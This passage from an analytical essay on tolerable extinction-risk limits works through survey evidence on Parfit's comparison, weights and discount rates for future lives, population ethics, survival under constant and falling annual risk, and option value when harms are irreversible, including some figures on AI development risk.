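Most of the limits and prices described so far count only people alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. In a passage quoted at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted one day, everything up to now would have taken less than a second.

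If only deaths count, Parfit's ranking is wrong by a wide margin, because killing the last 1% would add only 80 million deaths. The ranking makes sense if the survivors would rebuild and if it is a loss when people who could have lived never do. A limit on extinction risk can change by a factor of more than a million depending on whether that is a loss and how large it is.

### How people judge Parfit's comparison

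Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100%. Other groups saw altered versions. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad".

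| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survival leads to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British study had 1,251 participants. The team replicated it with 855 Americans and 196 students, and the pattern held in both samples, except that the American result for sterility did not differ significantly from the result for the basic version. Among 71 people committed to reducing existential risk, 86% of those who saw the basic version found extinction uniquely bad.

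Parfit was therefore right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder may exaggerate that neglect, since it directed participants to a particular consideration. The sterility version is awkward for safety regulation because it describes extinction without any deaths, so every limit based on deaths would permit it. Yet between 29% and 47% of respondents thought that the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

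In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China, and 66–70% said that extinction within a century would be bad. When asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, participants gave a median answer of 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese one, far above their median estimates of the actual likelihood, 5% and 15%. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not significantly lower the required probability or change people's priorities.

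These answers show that people do not naturally reason as Parfit did, even after training. They are not tolerability limits, because someone can rank healthcare above preventing a 5% risk of extinction and still object strongly to a company creating that risk.

### A formula with a weight for future lives

Let L be the expected loss that a regulator would tolerate, in lives per year. Let N be the number of people alive, F the number who would live later if humanity survived, and w the weight of one future life compared with one present life. The highest tolerable annual probability of extinction is then

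p = L / (N + wF).

For F, Bostrom gives a conservative figure of 10¹⁶, which assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years. If L is one life a year and N is 8 billion, the limits are:

| Weight of a future life (w) | Weighted future lives | Highest tolerable annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 0.001 | 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

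Even a weight of 0.001 makes the limit about 1,250 times stricter. Once w reaches 0.0000008, future people together count for as much as everyone now alive. A regulator could leave them out of the decision only by valuing each of them at less than a millionth of a living person, or by expecting far fewer of them. F also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last.

### Discounting future lives

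A regulator could also discount future lives, as economists do with money. About 130 million people are born each year. If births continued at that rate indefinitely, the discounted number of future lives would be 130 million divided by the annual discount rate.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, future lives count as 4.3 billion, about half the present population, and the limit tightens from 1 in 8 billion to 1 in 12 billion. At 0.1%, they count as 130 billion, about sixteen times the present population, and the limit is 1 in 138 billion. Without discounting, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are 1.25 million times the present population. Even a very low discount rate therefore removes nearly all of the effect that makes Parfit's argument powerful.

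Whether discounting is justified depends on the reason for it. Economists discount money partly because they expect people to be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but greater wealth is no reason to think their deaths will matter less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, and it is hard to name anything about those future people that would justify the ratio.

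A better reason to discount future lives is that something else may destroy humanity before they begin. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for this. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. A rate of 0.01% would give 1.3 trillion weighted lives, compared with 130 billion at Stern's rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average these totals. The result, 715 billion, corresponds to a rate of about 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

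Discounting for extinction has the odd effect of loosening the limit on each new hazard when the world is already more dangerous, because the future then counts for less. If other hazards posed a risk of 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the weighted future would shrink to 13 billion lives and the limit would loosen from 1 in 138 billion to 1 in 21 billion. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a related result in an economic model, where the risk of extinction makes people impatient in every case considered, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. Individual mortality also makes people impatient, but having children can at least partly offset that effect.

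This is reasonable for a single hazard if nobody can reduce the others, because less is lost if humanity would soon have died out anyway. It is a poor rule for a regulator responsible for all the hazards, because the people running each dangerous project could cite the other hazards as a reason for leniency.

### What population ethics does to the limit

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its main positions imply different values of w, and some do not fit the formula.

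Total views add up everyone's well-being, whenever they live. If future lives would be about as good as present ones, w is 1 and the limit is 1 in 10 quadrillion. Bostrom thinks future lives could be considerably better, because disease, poverty and injustice spoil so many lives today. That would push w above 1. F could also be much larger. Bostrom estimates that there would be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if humanity spread through space and most minds ran on computers. The limit would then be 1 in 10⁵².

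On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but a person who never exists loses nothing, so w is zero and the limit stays at 1 in 8 billion. The limit can be stricter if people now alive care about what happens after their deaths. If each regarded the end of humanity as a further loss half as bad as their own death, the limit would be 1 in 12 billion, the same as with a 3% discount rate.

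Neither position has clear public support. In another study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

Average views give no value to the number of lives in itself. Suppose that lives so far have had an average welfare of 10 on some scale. If 10¹⁶ future lives would average 12, survival would raise the overall average to almost 12, and extinction would forfeit that gain. If they would average 9, survival would lower the overall average, so extinction could count as an improvement even though every lost life would have been well worth living. The limit then depends on a forecast of how good life will be, and a small change in the forecast can replace a very strict limit with no limit at all. This is a serious objection to average views, although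 quality clearly matters to people as well. In the British sample, telling participants that the future would be very good raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad to 77%, compared with 50% when they were reminded that the future could be long.

Many people also believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Suppose, on this view, that happy future lives count for nothing and each miserable life counts as heavily against survival as a death counts against extinction. If more than 8 in 10 million of the 10¹⁶ future lives were miserable, they would outnumber the people alive today. N + wF would then be negative, and the formula would set no limit on extinction risk. Few people would welcome that conclusion. Only 7–9% of people in Coleman and colleagues' samples thought that extinction within a century would be good. In a milder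 version, happy lives can offset miserable ones but cannot otherwise count in favour of survival. If the future is good on balance, w is then zero, as on a person-affecting view.

Other reasons for preserving humanity do not depend on adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, the arts, the search for a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren, and he thinks people owe this project some loyalty. Bostrom adds that the living may have a duty as custodians to pass on what they inherited. A regulator could represent such duties by replacing wF with a fixed number of lives. If ending the human project were as bad as another 8 billion deaths, the limit would be 1 in 16 billion.

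That figure is arbitrary, and Adams's argument does not supply a better one. But the approach does not depend on guesses about the next billion years, and it is close to the reasons people give for why extinction would be bad. The participants surveyed by Coleman and colleagues most strongly endorsed three reasons: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

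### Equal protection for people who will exist

Safety regulators already protect future people from radioactive waste. Under international guidance, later generations should get at least the same protection as people living now. If a disposal site might leak in 5,000 years, its designers must keep the risk to people living nearby then within today's limits. Discounting future deaths at 3% a year would defeat this purpose, because a death 5,000 years from now would count for practically nothing.

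The rule protects people on the condition that they exist, so it does not show that w should be 1, although it seems to. It limits the risk to whoever lives near the site in the year 7000. If humanity has died out by then, nobody is exposed and the rule is still met. Like any limit on individual risk, it also does not depend on how many people there are. It therefore does not answer Parfit's question, which is about people who might never be born.

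Equal protection does apply to an extinction hazard that persists, such as a technology that creates a small risk of extinction every year for centuries. It means that people in 2200 should not face a higher annual risk than regulators would permit now, so a developer could not use a discount rate to excuse a danger that grows over time. Kent uses radiation policy differently, as a benchmark for how much catastrophe risk to accept. That comparison gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year with no weight on future lives, and Kent thinks there is a respectable case for a far stricter limit that counts them.

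### Huge numbers and tiny probabilities

Once future lives count in full, very small probabilities produce enormous expected losses. Häggström notes that a 1 in a million chance of extinction then means 10 billion expected deaths, instead of 8,000 if only people alive today count. With larger estimates of the future population, even the 1 in 10³⁰ chance he uses as an example of a negligible risk becomes intolerable, because at 10⁵² lives it amounts to 10²² expected deaths. A standard this strict would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing a street.

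The absurd demands come from the estimates that include space settlement and digital minds. With the conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, a 1 in 10³⁰ risk means an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁴ lives, and a risk a trillion times higher would raise that to only a hundredth of a life. A regulator cannot dismiss the larger estimates as improbable, because even a 1 in a billion chance that 10⁵² is right makes the expected number of future lives at least 10⁴³.

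*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty also arises in choices about a single person's life. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

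Any theory must respond in one of three ways to a series of exchanges that each offer an enormously larger prize at slightly greater risk. A reckless theory accepts every exchange, and so gives up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a vast one. A timid theory refuses at least one exchange. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Multiplying the probability of a future by the number of good lives in it, with no limit on that number, is reckless in this sense.

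One timid solution is to cap the total value of the future. If the cap were equivalent to a trillion present lives, the limit on extinction risk would be about 1 in a trillion, whatever anyone believed about space settlement. Somebody would have to choose the cap, as with Pindyck's cap on the value of consumption. Beckstead and Thomas also object that, under a cap, the importance of helping people on Earth can depend on how many good lives there have been in remote galaxies, because those lives may already have brought the total close to the cap.

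Another timid solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that such thresholds would not remove the case for giving priority to the far future. A forum *Summary* of the paper sets out the main replies:

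- Estimates of the risk of extinction this century are above any reasonable threshold. Any risk also falls below a threshold if someone describes it narrowly enough, such as extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055.
- The future is large even without space settlement or digital minds. If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 12 trillion future people in 87,000 years and 140 trillion in a million years.
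- If many asteroid defences each have a tiny chance of working, ignoring tiny chances means launching none of them, although launching them all would almost certainly save the Earth.

If each of a thousand laboratories created a 1 in a million risk of extinction every year, each risk would be below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, yet the total would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. British regulators already act on individual risks of 1 in a million, which are also below both thresholds. The case against ignoring small probabilities is therefore strong at the levels regulators normally use. It is much weaker at 1 in 10 quadrillion, because even ten billion projects at that level would together create a risk of only 1 in a million.

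Some philosophers would give up the calculation instead. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that the mathematics of decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that people can sometimes disregard it without being irrational. This is a sensible attitude for someone facing the devil's offers in Beckstead and Thomas's thought experiment, but a regulator who adopts it still needs a risk limit and would have to find the figure some other way.

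The problem also affects people who are unsure which ethical view is right. If someone gives the total view a 1% chance of being correct and otherwise counts only present people, their average w is 0.01. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the limit is then 1 in 100 trillion, which is 12,500 times stricter than the limit for present people alone. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people handle moral uncertainty by averaging in this way, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

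### Who should choose the weight

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to letting one ethical theory decide such matters for everyone. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that technology will transform human beings, and the view that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They doubt that most people share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but think relying on one alone is risky. They want researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from judging how bad it would be.

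Their criticism applies most directly to the 10⁵² figure. The 10¹⁶ figure requires only that a billion people live on Earth for as long as it remains habitable, without transformed humans or settlements in space. But giving each of those lives a weight of 1 is still an ethical choice, and readers can't see that choice in a limit of 1 in 10 quadrillion unless its author states w separately. Cremer and Kemp also point out that many moral theories explain why people should care about extinction without implying that nearly all value lies in the far future. The fixed weight for duties to successors is an example.

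Letting the public choose w is difficult because the results of a quick poll would depend partly on its wording. A short reminder about long-term consequences doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Cremer and Kemp recommend deliberation as well as surveys, because deliberation would give people time to consider both the victims and the future. Neither method can include future generations, who are most affected by the choice. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American project that started in May 2025 and plans nationally representative surveys, may provide better data.

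Häggström would leave future generations out of the argument about AI. He thinks the case for valuing the far future has considerable merit, but calls it "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years. If the risk is large, it is intolerable even without counting future generations. He judges the present risk to be in double-digit percentages, and even a 10% risk spread over a century would be more than 8 million times the limit of 1 in 8 billion per year.

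Leaving out future generations is harder to justify when someone argues that people now alive should accept a large risk for their own benefit. In the simple model behind Bostrom's break-even risk of 97%, superintelligence adds 1,360 years to each of 8 billion lives, or about 10¹³ years of life in all. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, they would live 10¹⁸ years in all. If all these years count equally and launching superintelligence would not add to the future ones, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 1 in 92,000.

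## What a constant annual risk implies for long-run survival

Many of the strictest limits depend on Bostrom's billion-year future, which assumes that nothing else destroys humanity first. Because small annual risks add up, humanity would have at least even odds of lasting that long only if the annual risk from all causes combined averaged no more than about 1 in 1.4 billion.

### Survival under a constant risk

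If the annual risk is p, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − p. To survive t years it must get through every one of them, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − p)^t.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), so S(t) is close to e^(−pt). Survival then depends only on the product of risk and time. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for a century is about as dangerous as 1 in 10,000 a year for a thousand years.

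With a constant annual risk p, the average time until the catastrophe is 1/p years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. The half-life, after which the chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is about 0.69/p years. It is shorter than the average because a few very long survivals pull the average up.

| Annual risk | Half-life (years) | Chance of surviving a century | 10,000 years | A million years |
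|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 90.5% | 0.0045% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 99.0% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 690 million | 99.99999% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

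If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, HSE's upper limit for a member of the public, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as agriculture has existed.

A regulator could also start from a survival target and work backwards. For a probability R of surviving T years, the combined annual risk from all hazards must stay below about −ln(R)/T. If R is 99%, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 a year for a century and 1 in 100 million a year for a million years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) derives an annual limit for space settlements from a 99% chance of surviving a century, but offers this target as a design example, not a standard for society. The period chosen usually matters more than the percentage. Accepting a 90% chance instead of 99% loosens the limit about tenfold, while planning for a million years instead of a century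 tightens it 10,000-fold.

The best-known official figure for the annual risk is 0.1%, from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government. This is much higher than most of these limits. At that rate, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, and the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is 1 in 22,000. Stern chose the figure for discounting and did not propose it as a tolerable level of risk.

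### Repeated decisions

The same arithmetic applies to a series of decisions. Someone might accept a certain risk for AI development as a whole, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2%. Häggström warns against allowing that same risk again for each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of survival would fall below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

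This calculation assumes that each release brings a new, independent risk. If the 2% were the chance that one shared safety method does not work at all, and any release would expose the fault, later releases would add no risk and the total would stay at 2%. But each new model may be more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models is limited evidence about the next.

Monthly risks accumulate in the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. One company that used its full allowance would create a risk of about 11% in a year, and five such companies would together create a risk of about 45%.

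In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling over a development period of up to 30 months guarantees only that the total probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. The simulated risk is much lower, at 8% under one of the plans he studies, because the monthly risk does not stay at the ceiling throughout. Gan points out that a budget for the total risk would limit that total probability directly.

### When a falling risk leaves a chance of survival

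Any constant annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the end, because each year multiplies the chance of survival by the same number below 1. This isn't necessarily true of a falling risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity can survive its own technology indefinitely only if the risks, added up over all future time, have a finite sum.

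Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% this century and halves with each century after that. The yearly risks add up to 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and so on, for a total of 0.2. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then about e^(−0.2), or 82%.

If the annual risk declines more slowly, catastrophe may still be certain eventually. Suppose the risk in year n is 0.1/(100 + n). It also starts at 0.1% and halves in the first century, but the next halving takes two centuries and the one after that takes four. The sum of the annual risks then grows without limit, which makes catastrophe certain, though it may take a very long time. The chance of surviving a million years is about 40%, and a billion years about 20%. A regulator who plans for a fixed period therefore needs to know the sum over that period, and can ignore whether it would stay finite for ever.

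### Uncertainty about the annual risk

All these figures treat the annual risk as known. Suppose instead that it is constant but equally likely to be Stern's 0.1% or 0.01%. The average is 0.055%, and a risk of that size would give humanity a 0.4% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The correct method is to average the chances of survival under the two risks, 0.0045% and 37%, which gives 18%, about 45 times as high.

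The two methods differ because the chance of survival falls steeply at first as the risk rises, then levels off near zero. The lower risk therefore raises the chance of survival by far more than the higher risk can reduce it. Over a single century the difference is tiny, since both methods give about 95%.

Survival would also be evidence that the risk was low. After 1,000 years without a catastrophe, someone who had started with even odds between the two figures would think the lower one more likely. Their estimate of the annual risk would have fallen from 0.055% to 0.036%, although the true risk had not changed. A very long future is therefore hard to rule out. Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

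None of this is a reason to tolerate more risk now, because the risk in the coming year is still 0.055% and a longer expected future means there is more to lose.

### Whether the danger will pass

How much a year's risk matters depends on the risks in later years. If the annual risk is always p, humanity can expect about 1/p more years if it survives this one. Removing this year's risk entirely eliminates a probability p of losing those years, so on average it gains one year. This gain is the same whether p is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

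David Thorstad builds on this result in *High risk, low reward*, using a model he credits to Toby Ord. He argues that believing existential risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable, although many people hold both beliefs. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries at today's value, and halving this century's risk adds half a century. Even cutting the risk in every century by a tenth would add only five-ninths of a century.

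Even if future lives improve or populations grow, reducing this century's risk is worth far less if the risk stays high in later centuries. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

Ord himself thinks the danger is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils". Thorstad extends the model to include it, with a risk of 20% per century during the period and a lower, constant risk afterwards. The table shows the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

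| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The same figures can be applied to a project that *adds* two percentage points of risk this century. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, the project reduces the expected length of human existence by 16,000 years. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, the reduction is 10 years. A limit based on expected loss could therefore be 1,600 times stricter if we assume the risk will fall.

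Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon or so completely. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their account is not detailed enough to support a large enough fall in risk. For example, greater unity between countries would help, because each country would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe and so has too little reason to prevent one. But a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most 20 times as much reason to do so if it took everyone's interests into account. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger.

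These are good reasons not to assume a safe future, but *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, objects that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of ever reducing existential risk to near zero. His table supports the objection. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to the most hopeful case in it and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay that high. The hopeful case would have to be much less likely than 1% to have little effect on this average.

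### Yearly and cumulative risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) also argues that analysts confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future. Its main example is Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ future lives by 10⁻⁸ to get this figure.

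The multiplication is valid only if the 10⁻⁸ is an extra chance of surviving the entire billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires a risk of at most about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) If the present risk is 15–20% per century, as some people estimate, it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries to give even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long.

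Thorstad is right that the claim is misleading if the risk is constant. But if nearly all the danger lies in this century, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ adds almost 10⁻⁸ to the chance of a very long future, and Bostrom's figure is roughly correct. Quoting the figure without saying which pattern of risk it assumes is therefore a mistake.

Leaving out other hazards can have a similar effect. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in every century, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With a 2% biological risk per century, the programme would save a year of life for about 13 cents. When Thorstad recalculates with a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to $50, because other catastrophes would destroy most of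 the future that the programme protects. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250.

### Whether faster growth makes humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe one way the danger might end. In their simplest model, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, as it might if the danger came from the existence of nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. They call this state risk. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level. A stage of technology with a 0.1% annual risk carries an 18% risk of catastrophe if it lasts 200 years, and a 9.5% risk if it lasts 100. Staying at that stage forever would make catastrophe eventually certain, even if every later stage were more dangerous for a time.

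That result helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. In a second model, new technology always adds danger, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The annual risk rises and then falls. If the risk aversion coefficient is above 1, the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever; otherwise, catastrophe is certain.

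In their simulation, the chance of long-run survival is about 65% with a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but a one-off risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

Thorstad criticised an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption, not technology, as the source of danger. The later model makes the risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets his criticism. His other objections are harder to answer. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also has a single planner who chooses well, whereas countries have little reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits others.

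The case for speed also assumes that all technologies advance together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures improve only with time, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. Their conclusion is also weaker for what they call transition risk, the risk from developing new technologies. If each invention carries a separate risk, developing them faster only means facing the same risks sooner, while stopping avoids the remaining ones. If simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, speed adds risk. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", provided that some risky technology already exists.

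A well-timed slowdown can lower the risk even when the risk depends on time spent at dangerous levels. Gan models the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control of AI, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the early models are relatively safe and the computing power that builds up lets developers pass through the later stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because it prolongs the time spent with dangerous models.

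A limit on annual risk can favour the path that is more dangerous over the long run. If one path carries a risk of 0.1% every year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If another carries a risk of 1% a year for ten years and 1 in a million a year after that, the chance of surviving the same period is 90%. An annual limit of 0.1% would permit the first path and forbid the second. A limit on total risk would favour the second, but that choice would rely on a forecast of later safety that nobody could check until after the ten dangerous years.

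## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Forecasts of safety may improve with time, but a better forecast is no use to people who have already made an irreversible choice. A simple comparison of expected benefits and harms leaves out this disadvantage of choosing early. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, first for decisions about wilderness and more recently for decisions about AI.

### From wild land to factories

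Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it after learning that its natural value is low, but one who develops it cannot undo the development after learning that the value is high. Henry (1974) made a similar argument in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

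Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the resulting extra value of preservation. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Risk aversion is not required, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should count this value.

Companies face the same problem when they consider building a factory they could not resell. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a company should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information it expects to gain by waiting is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory, known as real options, in a 1994 book. The theory treats the chance to invest like a financial option, which has a value of its own that the holder gives up by using it.

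### A two-period example

Suppose a technology is unsafe with probability p. If it is safe, it yields a benefit B in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, building it causes a permanent loss of 100B. Future benefits and losses count as much as present ones.

1. If the choice is now or never, building pays as long as 2(1 − p) > 100p, which means that p must be below 2/102, or 1.96%.
2. If waiting one period reveals the truth, people can build in the second period only if the technology is safe. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)B.
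3. Building at once beats waiting only if 2(1 − p) − 100p > 1 − p, which means that p must be below 1/101, or 0.99%.

The chance to learn therefore halves the risk worth taking today, although the technology is exactly as dangerous as before.

| Probability that the technology is unsafe | Build now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.49B | 0.995B | 0.495B |
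| 1% | 0.98B | 0.99B | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.47B | 0.985B | 0 |
| 3% | −1.06B | 0.97B | 0 |

(The zeros are cases where people who had learned nothing would do best never to build.)

The table also separates two kinds of option value. Traeger (2014) worked out how they are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, the third column minus the fourth. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting when one can learn, the third column minus the second. At a risk of 1.5%, the quasi-option value is 0.985B and Dixit and Pindyck's is 0.515B. At 0.5%, the quasi-option value is still 0.5B, but waiting would be a mistake because it gives up a larger first-period benefit.

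The limit falls by half because the example has only two periods. If a safe technology yielded B in each of 20 periods, the now-or-never limit would be 16.7%, but the limit for building at once would stay at 0.99%, because waiting would still forgo only one period's benefit. The break-even risks calculated by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner compare building a technology with never having it. Where a short delay would reveal much of the danger, the risk worth taking now could be many times lower than these. Waiting can also allow a technology to be built that a now-or-never decision would reject, such as one with a 3% risk in the two-period example, if it turns out to be safe.

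### Weaker tests and costlier delays

Waiting rarely reveals for certain whether a technology is safe. Suppose that a test during the first period detects an unsafe technology with probability d and never raises a false alarm. Building at once is then better than waiting if the risk is below 1/(1 + 100d). If the test catches 90% of unsafe technologies, this limit is 1.10%. If it catches only half, the limit is back at 1.96%, so the test makes no difference. A weak test is more useful when the benefits last longer. With 20 periods of benefit, any test that catches more than 5% of unsafe technologies lowers the limit.

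If people can learn only by building, they lose a period's benefit by waiting and learn nothing, so the limit is again 1.96%. That removes the argument for delay, but building is still not a sensible experiment, because people would learn that the technology was unsafe by suffering the loss.

Delay can also permanently destroy benefits. If waiting would halve the second period's benefit, building at once is worthwhile up to a catastrophe risk of 1.48%. If waiting would eliminate that benefit, the choice really is now or never. Waiting has a similar effect if it exposes people to another danger. Suppose there is a 0.5% risk of a different, equally bad catastrophe in the first period, which a safe version of the technology would have prevented. The limit for building at once is then 1.49%.

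Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when development is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later.

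### Sunstein's precautionary principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a rule for regulators based on option value. Under this rule, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay a premium to keep the option of preventing it later. He did not set a general figure for the premium. In the example, at a risk of 1.5%, it could be as much as 0.515B on top of the benefit forgone in the first period.

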